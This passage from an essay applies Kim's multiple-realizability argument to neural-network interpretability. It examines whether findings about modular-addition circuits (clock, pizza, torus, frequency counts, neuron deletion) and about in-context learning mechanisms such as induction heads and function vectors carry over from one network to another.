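For every neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that made it most active. If the neuron's phases match, both waves peak at the same number, so this pair lies on the line *a* = *b*. They also recorded the center of each neuron's activity, in case the peak was misleading. They then compared the designs with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if two distributions are identical. Between constant and ordinary attention, it was 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centers. The appendix gives slightly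 higher values for what appears to be the same comparison:

| Designs compared | Peaks | Centers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.0338 | 0.0210 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.0968 | 0.0583 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.1239 | 0.0689 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.1723 | 0.1947 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.1987 | 0.2126 |
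| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.2889 | 0.2614 |

With either set of numbers, the supposed pizza and clock designs are more alike than any other pair. They still differ by more than chance would explain, and neurons in networks with ordinary attention lie further from the line.

The comparison also pools neurons from all networks of the same design. Zhong and colleagues never claimed that ordinary attention always produces a clock, and they trained a pizza network with it themselves, so the pool could hide a minority of clocks. The group behind the comparison did examine each network's shape in a separate experiment, with 100 seeds for each design at one, two and three layers. They counted the holes in each shape, because a disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed space. In the first layer, both types of attention mostly gave discs.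 Later layers gave discs or circles.

### What did Zhong's measurements detect?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance mainly detect whether the phases match. That would explain why Models A and B scored so differently on these measures even if both contain a disc. The two designs without attention are at opposite extremes. Networks that add the embeddings look like perfect pizzas, and networks that put them side by side look like extreme clocks, even though they have no attention with which to multiply the inputs. Networks with ordinary attention are spread widely between the two.

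Another way of writing the simple neuron shows how this could happen:

preactivation = 2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) × cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2)

A neuron's two waves cancel when the first factor is zero. If the phases match, this happens when the inputs are opposite each other. On a circle of 12 at frequency 1, the waves for 1 and 7 then cancel in every neuron. But if ψ is half a turn away from φ, a neuron can respond strongly to 1 and 7, and its waves cancel for pairs of equal numbers instead. In a network with many different phase gaps, some neurons respond to the pairs that others miss, so the score of the right answer depends very little on the difference between the inputs, just as in a clock.

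This accounts well for the networks without attention, but less well for Model B. Its disc implies that the phases nearly match, at least at frequency 21, and matched phases should make the gradients symmetric. One possible explanation is that a small shift in an embedding also changes the attention proportions, which would affect the gradients but might hardly show in the shape formed by the 3,481 actual pairs. Model B's high distance irrelevance may arise because several circles compensate for one another. Yip and colleagues had already found a network with constant attention whose logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula.

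The group's own figures also show a difference between the two attention designs, although the group describes them as close on Zhong's measures. The discrepancy is only about 0.21 for distance irrelevance, but it is 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the group's table labels a very strong difference. The appendix also concludes that networks with attention are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their first layer contains the vector-addition disc. So ordinary attention probably does change the computation somewhat, even though the disc remains.

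### How much depends on the first layer?

The disc describes what the first hidden layer receives, and for three of the four designs the result was close to inevitable. Without attention, or with constant attention, this layer receives only weighted sums of the embeddings, which contain no products. Only the design with ordinary attention could have produced a clock before the hidden layer, so it provides the only real test.

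In that design, attention does multiply a little. According to the appendix, some first-layer neurons combine the simple form with a wave in *a* + *b*, and attention is a weak extra source of such waves. In deeper transformers, McCracken and colleagues needed waves in *a* + *b* to fit many of the later neurons, whereas separate waves were enough throughout the plain networks.

The claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is therefore too strong if it means that attention never multiplies the inputs. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that attention alone rarely finishes the addition before the hidden layer. Even this may depend on training, since the McGill group trained the 703 networks on 90% of the pairs, while Nanda and colleagues used 30%.

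In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues find pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both attention designs, and clock-like waves in *a* + *b* in the later layers and the logits. On this more useful account, pizza and clock are an early and a late stage of one computation. The network combines the points, and the hidden layer then turns the result into a wave in the sum. This fits the earlier finding that Nanda's hidden layer had to produce most of the products.

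### Research since the challenge

Researchers have not agreed on one view. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently support the simple-neuron model in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on sums modulo 23 and found that each neuron settled on one frequency. Its output phase was double its input phase, as the model predicts when φ = ψ. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, so the neurons' errors canceled out as in a majority vote. However, this network adds the two embeddings before the hidden layer, so φ and ψ had to be equal, and the result doesn't show what attention does.

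Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still treat the pizza as a separate algorithm. They trained networks on sums modulo 31 with more than ten training procedures and found none that used the pizza algorithm, with distance irrelevance above 0.97 throughout. In the procedures they examined most closely, adding the pizza formula to the clock formula hardly improved the fit to the logits. But their networks receive the two inputs side by side, a design that tends to produce a torus. A torus would give the same high scores, so their result does not favor the clock over the torus.

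Other papers still use the older terms without defending them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes Nanda's transformer as a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the work that unifies them.

### Is the torus a second mechanism?

If Models A and B both work with discs, the torus is a better candidate than the clock for a second realizer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* puts the torus and the disc in one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is a weak reason to group them. The torus is the two embedding circles taken together, so any first layer that takes weighted sums of them must produce the torus or a projection of it.

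The paper also suggests that all four designs approximate one map from the torus to the circle. That map is given by the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. Any network that represents numbers on a circle and adds them correctly has to approximate it, whatever procedure it uses, so sharing the map amounts to little more than sharing the function.

A better reason to group them is that their neurons have the same form and follow the same rule for scoring answers. They differ only in how the phases are distributed, and there are intermediate cases among networks with ordinary attention. But this difference has consequences. A network with a disc needs another circle to add opposite pairs, while one with a torus does not, because a torus keeps those pairs separate. The group also found that the torus led to a clean circle after a single hidden layer, while the other designs produced a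 ring of uneven width.

Whether modular-addition solvers resemble jade depends on which of these accounts is right. If Zhong and colleagues are right, the clock and the pizza are like jadeite and nephrite, though imperfectly, because both circuits use circles and their logit formulas differ by only one factor. A finding that depends on the circles could therefore apply to both circuits, even if a finding about how they multiply could not.

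If both circuits are discs with slightly different phases, they are more like large and small crystals of jadeite than like jadeite and nephrite. Kim's argument would not apply to them, since he never denied that evidence carries over within one mineral. The researcher could expect her deletion result to hold in both circuits, other things being equal, but she would have tested only one mechanism. Neither Kim nor his critics could use the circuits as an example, because the critics need a generalization that holds across mechanisms that really differ.

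The third possibility is that the networks share a general method but differ in how they carry it out. They would all combine waves at a few frequencies, but some would use a disc, some a torus, and some a little multiplication by attention. Whether a finding about one network carried over to another would depend on whether it came from the shared method or from how that network carried it out. Block similarly distinguishes what the demands of a task explain from the peculiarities of a mechanism. Jade has no counterpart to the shared method, because nothing about being jade explains why its two minerals should share a further property.

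The evidence favors the second possibility for Models A and B, and the third once we include networks that receive their inputs side by side. But the disc theorem assumes wave-shaped neurons, so it does not apply to networks without them. Some networks with no circle, such as those whose numbers lie roughly along a line, may lack such neurons. These networks are now more promising candidates than the clock for a realizer that differs from the pizza as much as Kim's argument requires.

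## Which findings carry over from one modular-addition network to another?

Researchers can apply Kim's test to particular findings without first settling how many mechanisms there are. After observing a property in one set of networks, they can check whether other networks have it too. The property must be one that a network could lack and still get every sum right. This excludes properties that every solver has by definition, such as answering 7 to 3 + 4.

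The table lists nine cases. Few were attempts to project a finding, so "checked in" means only that someone measured the same property in those networks. "Plain" networks are those without attention.

| Finding | Seen in | Checked in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers lie on circles | Ordinary attention | Constant attention, plain networks | Usually held |
| First-layer neurons add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* | Plain networks | Both attention designs, an adder inside a larger task | Mostly held |
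| The right answer's logit does not depend on *a* − *b* | Ordinary attention | Constant attention | Usually failed |
| The right answer's logit does not depend on *a* − *b* | Ordinary attention | Plain networks with side-by-side inputs | Held |
| Three circles are enough for most sums | Both attention designs, *n* = 59 | Plain networks, *n* = 31 | Failed |
| Part of the hidden layer does most of the work | One standard optimizer | Eight other optimizers | Held for seven |
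| The number of frequencies grows with log *n* | Networks with trained embeddings | One hidden layer, no trained embedding | Failed |
| Networks favor frequencies that give exact cosets | *n* = 66 | *n* = 91 | Failed |
| Circles have companions at twice the frequency | One pizza network | Plain networks, *n* = 91 | Failed |

### Circles and waves

Circles have the best record of carrying over from one network to another. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found them and calls the pattern a robust regularity. But in one of those studies, by Zhong and colleagues, most of the transformers failed a strict test for circles. McCracken and colleagues propose an explanation for the non-circular shapes. They plotted the embeddings of a network trained on sums modulo 91 along two directions at a time. The plot was a circle when the two directions had the same frequency and a looping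 curve when the frequencies differed. This explains some of the non-circular shapes but probably not the failures, because the test requires only a single wave along each direction, and a network like this one would pass it.

The neurons that add two waves have also turned up in a new setting. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems that give a value, such as *b* = 17, and require the network to compute *b* + 19 modulo 59. The network has to look up *b* before it can add, but the neurons that do the adding still combine one wave in each number, as in networks that only add. Those neurons receive almost exactly the sum of the two numbers' vectors, as in the pizza mechanism, although the attention was free to learn something else. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adding circuit, it got 99.94% of all pairs right. They analyzed only one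 training run in this detail.

Some networks are exceptions of the kind Fodor was willing to tolerate. McCracken and colleagues trained plain networks on sums modulo 91 from 100,000 random seeds, and about a quarter of the networks had some neurons that mixed several related frequencies. In one such network, deleting all four neurons in a mixed group hardly affected accuracy.

### Does the difference between the inputs matter?

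Someone who had studied only Model B would have expected the difference between the inputs to have little effect on the right answer's logit in Model A, and would have been wrong. Kim would expect the finding not to carry over if the two models really have different mechanisms.

But the finding did carry over to the plain networks of Sager and colleagues, which receive their inputs side by side and whose design is at least as unlike Model B's. It also did not carry over reliably within Model B's own design, where distance irrelevance varies widely. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a network's score depends on how well its frequencies complement one another and on how far apart the two phases are in each neuron. Knowing these two things about a new network would allow a better prediction than knowing whether it is labelled "clock" or "pizza".

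### How many circles can a network lose?

Model B still got every sum right, and Model A got most of them, when each had only enough embedding directions left for three circles. Sager and colleagues ran a similar test on plain networks with *n* = 31, where there are 15 possible frequencies. Their standard network got 57% of unseen sums right with the four strongest frequencies, 97% with eight, and 100% with ten.

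A weaker version of the finding, without the number, does carry over. Four frequencies chosen at random gave only 21%, so these networks depend on their leading frequencies, as Models A and B do. Generalizations about networks can often be kept true by making them less precise, but this also makes them less useful for predicting what a new network will do.

The fit of the clock formula also varies between networks. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits of Nanda's network. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained, a similar fit accounted for 57% under the standard training rule, and for 42% and 90% under two others. In the 57% and 42% networks, the fitted waves alone still classified every unseen pair correctly, although much of the variation in the logits has some other source.

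### Deleting neurons

Sager and colleagues also come close to running the deletion test on the researcher's fifty networks. During training, each neuron receives an error signal, and they call the size of this signal the neuron's credit. An optimizer turns these signals into weight changes. With Adam, a standard optimizer, some neurons get too little credit to offset weight decay, so their weights shrink. In a hidden layer of 256 neurons, about 84 ended up nearly unused, but none did when Sager and colleagues gave every neuron the same amount of credit.

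| | Standard training | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons, of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, weakest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs of further training to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

An epoch is one pass through the training examples. Both networks use waves, and the checks that Sager and colleagues made suggest that they run the same algorithm. (The equal-credit network got 97.6% of unseen sums right, so it is not strictly a solver.)

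The researcher deleted a tenth of each network's neurons, which would be about 26 here. Both networks would keep most of their accuracy if she chose the weakest neurons. If she chose the most damaging ones, the standard network would get fewer than half of the unseen sums right, while the other would still get more than half. Her result therefore depends on how she picked the neurons and how she trained the networks, even if every network adds in the same way.

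Sager and colleagues tested the cause directly. When they adjusted only the weight decay for each neuron and left the error signals unchanged, the work spread out just as it had before. When they equalized the credit but kept each neuron's ratio of credit to decay unchanged, the work stayed concentrated. Of eight other optimizers, seven produced concentrated circuits. The exception, Nero, scales the signal for each neuron separately and uses no weight decay.

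The same condition applies to networks that do not add. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the hidden units were nearly unused under Adam with this form of weight decay, but only 1.3% were after Sager and colleagues balanced the decay. So the finding carries over from an adder to a language model trained with a similar rule, but not to another adder trained with a different one. For this finding, "network trained with Adam and coupled weight decay" is a better kind than "modular-addition solver". Such networks resemble Millikan's 1969 Valiants, which rust alike because of how the factory built them.

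### A law about the number of frequencies

McCracken and colleagues argue that the number of frequencies a network uses grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. This is the best candidate for a law that covers all modular-addition networks. If they are right, making *n* a hundred times larger adds only a few frequencies.

Their Theorem 4.7 gives a number of frequencies that is enough. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and adds up the clock logits for all of them. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, so its total is *m*. Let δ be the lead we want it to have over every wrong answer, as a fraction of *m*, and let ρ be the probability with which we want it to have that lead. Then it is enough that

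m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a success probability of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1. The bottom of the fraction is then 2.45. For *n* = 59, the top is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37, so *m* must be more than 4.65, and the network needs 5 frequencies. For *n* = 5,900, the top is 20.58, so *m* must be more than 8.41, and the network needs 9.

The logarithm appears because each frequency rules out a roughly constant share of the remaining wrong answers. At *n* = 59, the 58 wrong answers form 29 pairs, since answers equally far above and below the right one always get the same score. With a margin of 0.1, the formula is equivalent to assuming that each new frequency leaves about 29% of the remaining pairs too close in score to the right answer. The expected number of such pairs is 0.22 after four frequencies and 0.06 after five, so five frequencies keep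 the chance of failure within the permitted 10%. At *n* = 5,900 there are about a hundred times as many pairs, and four more frequencies are enough to stay within that limit.

McCracken and colleagues describe the calculation as a heuristic. It treats all frequencies as equally strong and replaces each cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak. They say it is unclear which values of ρ and δ suit real networks. With a probability of 0.5 and a margin of about 0.16, the requirement becomes ln *n*, or about 4.1 at *n* = 59. Experiments can therefore test whether the requirement grows logarithmically with *n*, but can hardly test the exact numbers.

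To test the shape, they counted frequencies in transformers with both types of attention, for moduli from 7 to about 4,000, and in plain networks, for moduli from 3 to 4,999. The moduli included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers. They report that logarithmic curves fit the counts with a very high R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. The same shape appeared in all three designs, so the generalization holds across architectures, and also across mechanisms if clocks and pizzas are two mechanisms rather than one.

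The number of frequencies is less stable. At *n* = 91, widening the hidden layer from 128 neurons to about 8,000 lowered the count, and so did adding layers. McCracken and colleagues also changed the training settings along with the modulus. In the plain networks, they lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the weight decay from 0.005 to 0.0000005, and they increased the width as *n* grew. The fitted curve may partly reflect those choices. For *n* = 31, the formula with the values used above gives 5 frequencies. The standard network of Sager and colleagues needed 6.7 on average to recover 95% of its accuracy, and another training rule raised this to 9.3. Results at one modulus can't refute a claim about how the count grows with *n*, but they show that *n* alone doesn't determine it.

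### Networks that use every frequency

The law does not hold for networks with one hidden layer, one-hot inputs and no trained embedding. A one-hot input represents the number 3 as a list of *n* digits, all zero except for a 1 in the place that stands for 3. These networks learn about *n*/2 frequencies, which is all there are. That means 29 at *n* = 59, where the formula gives 5, and 2,950 at *n* = 5,900, where it gives 9. The *n* = 23 network of He and colleagues was of this type and used all 11 frequencies.

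McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number of frequencies a network learned. They say they do not know why. Their theorem cannot explain the reduction, because it shows only that a few frequencies are enough, and a network could still learn more than it needs.

An earlier proof by Morwani and colleagues makes the exception look like the more natural case. As summarized in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), the proof concerns wide networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. For weights of a given size, the network of this kind with the largest margin between right and wrong answers uses every frequency. The proof describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. Still, if more frequencies give larger margins, it is an open question why networks with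 embeddings use only a few.

The neurons have the same form in both types of network, with one wave for each input. To treat the exception as another finding that fails to carry over to a different mechanism, Kim would have to say that a network with 29 circles has a different mechanism from one with 5. He would then be using the failed finding to define the difference that was supposed to explain the failure. The exception follows a difference in architecture that has little to do with the difference between clocks and pizzas.

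McCracken and colleagues found that frequencies giving exact cosets were more common than others at *n* = 66, but in their 100,000 runs at *n* = 91 (7 × 13), all frequencies were about equally common. Perhaps exact cosets help more when the modulus has very small factors, as 66 does. Someone who had studied only *n* = 66 would have had no reason to expect this difference, given what they knew of the function and the mechanism.

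The other finding is more closely tied to the mechanism. Model A's companion circles, at twice the frequency of the main ones, help it with opposite inputs. The plain networks at *n* = 91 showed the reverse pattern, in that a network that used frequency 2 was less likely than usual to use 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues suggest that related frequencies would raise the scores of the same wrong answers. Their plain networks receive the inputs side by side, so they can tell opposite pairs apart without companions. Of the failures here, this one is closest to what Kim describes, because the finding concerns a peculiarity of one mechanism and doesn't carry over to networks that can work without it.

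### Why waves form in training

A common cause would give a better reason to project a finding to other networks than a run of successes, and several papers from 2026 look for one. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the training data. If the first input is 3, the answer is always the second input moved three places around the circle, and every other first input gives a similar shift. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the only patterns that keep their form under every shift. As a result, while the weights are still small, each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others.

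Each frequency in a neuron has a separate wave strength for the first input, the second input and the answer. Each strength grows roughly in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks all three. If all three strengths are 0.02 for one frequency and 0.01 for another, the products are 0.0004 and 0.0001. The first frequency therefore grows twice as fast relative to its size, and the gap keeps widening. If no frequency grows quickly enough to offset the decay, the neuron's weights shrink toward zero.

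He and colleagues had already described this competition and called it a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. A frequency does best if it starts strong and with well-aligned phases. Their analysis assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights, while Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the data. Both proofs concern two-layer networks with small initial weights. He and colleagues developed most of their theory for neurons that square their input, but their experiments used the more common neurons that replace negative inputs with zero.

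Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied a later stage, in which a network already gets all its training examples right but still fails on new ones. In 20 runs at *n* = 31, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss, a measure of error and uncertainty on the training examples, varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, the share of the hidden activity that depended only on *a* + *b* rose from about 2% to 12%. They saw similar late learning in deeper networks and in a one-block transformer. Their theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer that start from specially constructed weights, and they did not prove that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches such weights.

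The shift pattern is a good candidate for a common cause because it is a property of the sums, not of any one architecture. It gives us some reason to expect waves in a new design, even one whose circuit nobody has examined, and the experiments on transformers support that expectation. But this cause operates through training, so it gives no reason to expect waves in an adder built by hand or in one that stores all 3,481 answers in a table, though both perform modular addition. The grouping that supports the projection is closer to networks that learned these sums by gradual adjustment from small random weights. That excludes some systems that compute the function, but it isn't limited to networks with the same circuit.

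The theory gives much less support to the law about the number of frequencies. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that for modular addition each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies, so a wide network will contain all of them. The proof covers the networks that break the logarithmic law, which have two layers, one-hot inputs and no trained embedding, and it explains why they break it. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the networks that obey the law, so the evidence for projecting it to other networks consists of McCracken and colleagues' measurements in the designs and training settings they tested.

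### From sums to permutations

The most ambitious projection went beyond addition to other mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. Addition modulo *n* gives a basic example. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a more complicated group, in which the order of the operations matters.

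A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks handle every group the same way, by turning the inputs into matrices and multiplying them, as the clock circuit does with rotations. They applied this account to modular addition and permutations.

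Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets. For example, all the reorderings that move the object in first place to third place form a coset. If one reordering moves an object from first place to fourth, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to third, the two together move it from first to third. A network can identify the combined reordering from enough facts of this kind, without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues take this to refute the claim that networks use one matrix method for all groups.

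This case is a less clear example of failed projection than jade. Chughtai and colleagues had examined both addition and permutation networks, so they were not projecting from one type to an unexamined other. The two teams disagreed about how to describe networks trained in the same way, much as others disagree about clocks and pizzas. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later looked for an account that would cover both descriptions in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Permutation networks also perform a different function from addition networks, so even a clear failure to project from one type to the other would not show that addition networks differ among themselves.

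McCracken and colleagues have since conjectured that networks use cosets or approximate cosets for every group. They base this on their own work on addition and Stander's work on permutations, and they acknowledge that they have not explored the groups in between. Chughtai and colleagues had likewise generalized from two families of groups to all groups.

The proof by He and colleagues supports part of the earlier account more firmly. It shows that in a two-layer network trained on the complete table of any finite group, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation, meaning one that can't be split into smaller ones. (Frequencies play this role in modular addition.) The neuron's weights then follow one number computed from the matrix, not the whole matrix. So representations carry over from addition to permutations, at least in networks with one-hot inputs and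 neurons that square what they receive. This leaves open whether the network then combines the representations by anything like matrix multiplication.

The finding about unused neurons carried over more easily. Sager and colleagues repeated their experiment on networks that combine reorderings of five objects, and equal credit again led the networks to use more of the hidden layer. They could predict this without knowing which algorithm the networks used, because the training rule caused it.

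## Is "in-context learner" one kind or several?

The definition of an in-context learner doesn't specify which rules a network must be able to learn from its examples, or whether those rules must be new to it. Two in-context learners can therefore give the same outputs on everything in their training data but different outputs on new cases. Kim's argument doesn't apply to such networks, because they compute different functions. A finding that fails to carry over from one in-context learner to another supports his argument only if the two perform the same function by different mechanisms.

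### Four strategies for one task

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, produced both situations with one small task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. Each chain moved at random among ten states, and the probability of each next state depended only on the current one. Before training, they generated K random tables of these probabilities, each defining one chain, and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of the K chains, and the network had to predict the next state without a label identifying the chain.

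Depending on K and on the stage of training, the networks' predictions came close to those of one of four strategies. Suppose there are only two states, and the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A:

| Strategy | What it uses | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state has occurred | 3/8, because three of the eight states are B |
| 2-Gen | What has followed the current state | 3/4, because B followed three of the four earlier As |
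| 1-Mem | The stored chain that best fits the frequencies of single states | That chain's probability of B after A |
| 2-Mem | The stored chain that best fits the frequencies of neighboring pairs | That chain's probability of B after A |

The two memorizing strategies rely on the K tables, which the network stored in its weights during training. They average over the stored chains, giving the most weight to those that fit best. The two generalizing strategies use only the sequence.

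All four adapt to the context without changing the weights, so a network that follows any of them is arguably an in-context learner. Given a long sequence from one of the K chains, 2-Mem and 2-Gen make nearly the same predictions. 2-Mem reaches them from a shorter sequence, because recognizing a known chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. But if the sequence comes from a new chain, 2-Mem still uses its stored tables and predicts poorly, while 2-Gen works as well as before.

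Someone who had tested fifty 2-Gen networks on new chains could not expect a 2-Mem network to do equally well. We can explain why without mentioning mechanisms, because the two kinds of network do different things, as an adder and a subtractor do.

### One function, two circuits

In the 2-Gen networks, the first attention layer copies the preceding state into each position, so that the position holds a pair, such as "B, after A". The second attention layer compares the current state with these copies to find every position that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current state, then averages the states at those positions. In the example, those states are B, B, A and B. A component that retrieves what followed an earlier occurrence of the current item is called an induction head.

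The 2-Mem networks also begin by forming pairs. The first hidden layer turns each pair into a list of numbers, and the second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence instead of doing any matching. The second hidden layer then combines the average with the current state to produce the prediction. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector because it identifies the chain. When they took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it into a network processing another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the first chain's table.

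The circuit a network ends up with depends on the number of chains, K. All the networks start with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they go on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more, they switch abruptly to 2-Gen. Up to about 7,000 chains, they eventually drift from 2-Gen to 2-Mem. Beyond that number, Gibson and colleagues expect 2-Gen to last indefinitely. They could not confirm this by waiting, so they extrapolated from how the delay before the drift grew with K. Extrapolating from the share of chains the networks had memorized gave a similar limit, about 5,000.

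The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms an induction head before it memorizes the chains. An induction head takes about the same time to form whatever K is, but memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's learning without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the second hidden layer the identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage, mainly on how many tables the second hidden layer can retrieve.

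So far the two circuits perform different functions, but the averaging circuit can also generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with only this circuit and trained it on more and more chains. If the task vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a ten-by-ten table, the network learned to predict new chains about as well as 2-Gen does. They also restricted the second attention layer of a full transformer to plain averaging, which rules out an induction head. The same four strategies still appeared when that transformer was about 100 numbers wide.

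These networks meet Kim's condition, since they perform the same function as the networks with induction heads but by a different mechanism. An induction head looks up only what followed the current state. The averaging circuit has to summarize the whole table before it uses the current state, so it needs a wider network. The standard networks were 64 numbers wide, which was enough to generalize with an induction head but is too narrow for the averaging circuit to do as well. Because the mechanisms differ in this way, a finding about how narrow a network can be and still handle new chains would not carry over from one kind of network to the other.

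Gibson and colleagues saw the averaging circuit generalize only when they prevented an induction head from forming. In the unrestricted networks they analyzed, the circuit only memorized. The example shows that two dissimilar mechanisms can perform this function, but we can't tell from it how often training would produce a generalizing averaging circuit without that intervention.

### Copying tokens and copying functions

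Researchers first described induction heads in language models, where the items are tokens (words or parts of words). Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued for their importance in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and this measure improved sharply when induction heads appeared during training. Among the small models they tested that were made only of attention layers, one-layer models had heads that copy, but only the two-layer models, which can form induction heads, showed the large improvement.

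A basic induction head copies without regard to the wider context. If a text mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, the next "San" has two possible continuations. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some heads in later layers are adaptive, meaning they learn from the context which continuation to attend to, while others in earlier layers attend to both about equally. When the team disabled one head that supplies information about preceding tokens, an adaptive head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the right ones.

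A similar circuit can retrieve a function instead of a token. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, after which 3 + 3 should be 7. In Google's Gemma 2, one group of heads detects in each example that the answer differs from the expected sum. A second group retrieves this information at the new sum and adds one. With 16 examples, the model got 86% of such sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs during ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. They found the same groups of heads in three other models, with some variation.

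### Function vectors

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. proposed a different mechanism in 2023. To find it, a researcher runs a model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as naming a country's capital, and averages each attention head's output at the end of the prompt. She then inserts one head's average into the model while it reads a prompt in which the answers have been shuffled among the examples. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. The combined output of such heads is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples.

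Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads of each type. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. They then disabled heads and tested the models on tasks with ten examples each. Disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage in models above 1 billion parameters as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did much more damage.

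Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing the strongest induction heads clearly hurt performance. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also found that which type of head matters more depends on how in-context learning is measured. On Olsson's measure, which compares early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. "In-context learning" therefore covers two abilities that depend on different components even within a single model.

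Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but they saw no heads change in the opposite direction. So a finding about how a model learns in context may hold at one stage of training and fail later, even though the model can still learn in context.

Function vectors resemble Gibson's task vectors, since both summarize a task, but language models do more than average their examples. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), function-vector heads attend more to examples that make the task unambiguous. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined candidate heads in three models and found that some work against the correct answer. "Function-vector head" may itself name components with opposite effects.

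### Regression without changing the weights

On another account, in-context learning is gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment used to train networks, carried out inside the network as it reads its input. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for transformers trained on linear regression.

Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the rule is multiplication by some number *w*, and the new input is 3. Gradient descent could start from *w* = 0, which is off by 2 on the first example and by 4 on the second. It changes *w* in proportion to the sum of each error times its input, 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.2, *w* becomes 2 and the prediction is 6. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without representing *w*. It multiplies each example's output by its input and by the new input, adds up the results and scales the sum by 0.2, which gives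 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification, with a more flexible measure of similarity between inputs.

There is reason to doubt that language models learn in context by gradient descent. The main evidence comes from small networks trained on regression problems, and Lingfeng Shen and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether it applies to pretrained models. One step of gradient descent on all the examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their contributions. But Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that reordering the examples in a prompt often considerably changed a language model's preference between two labels.

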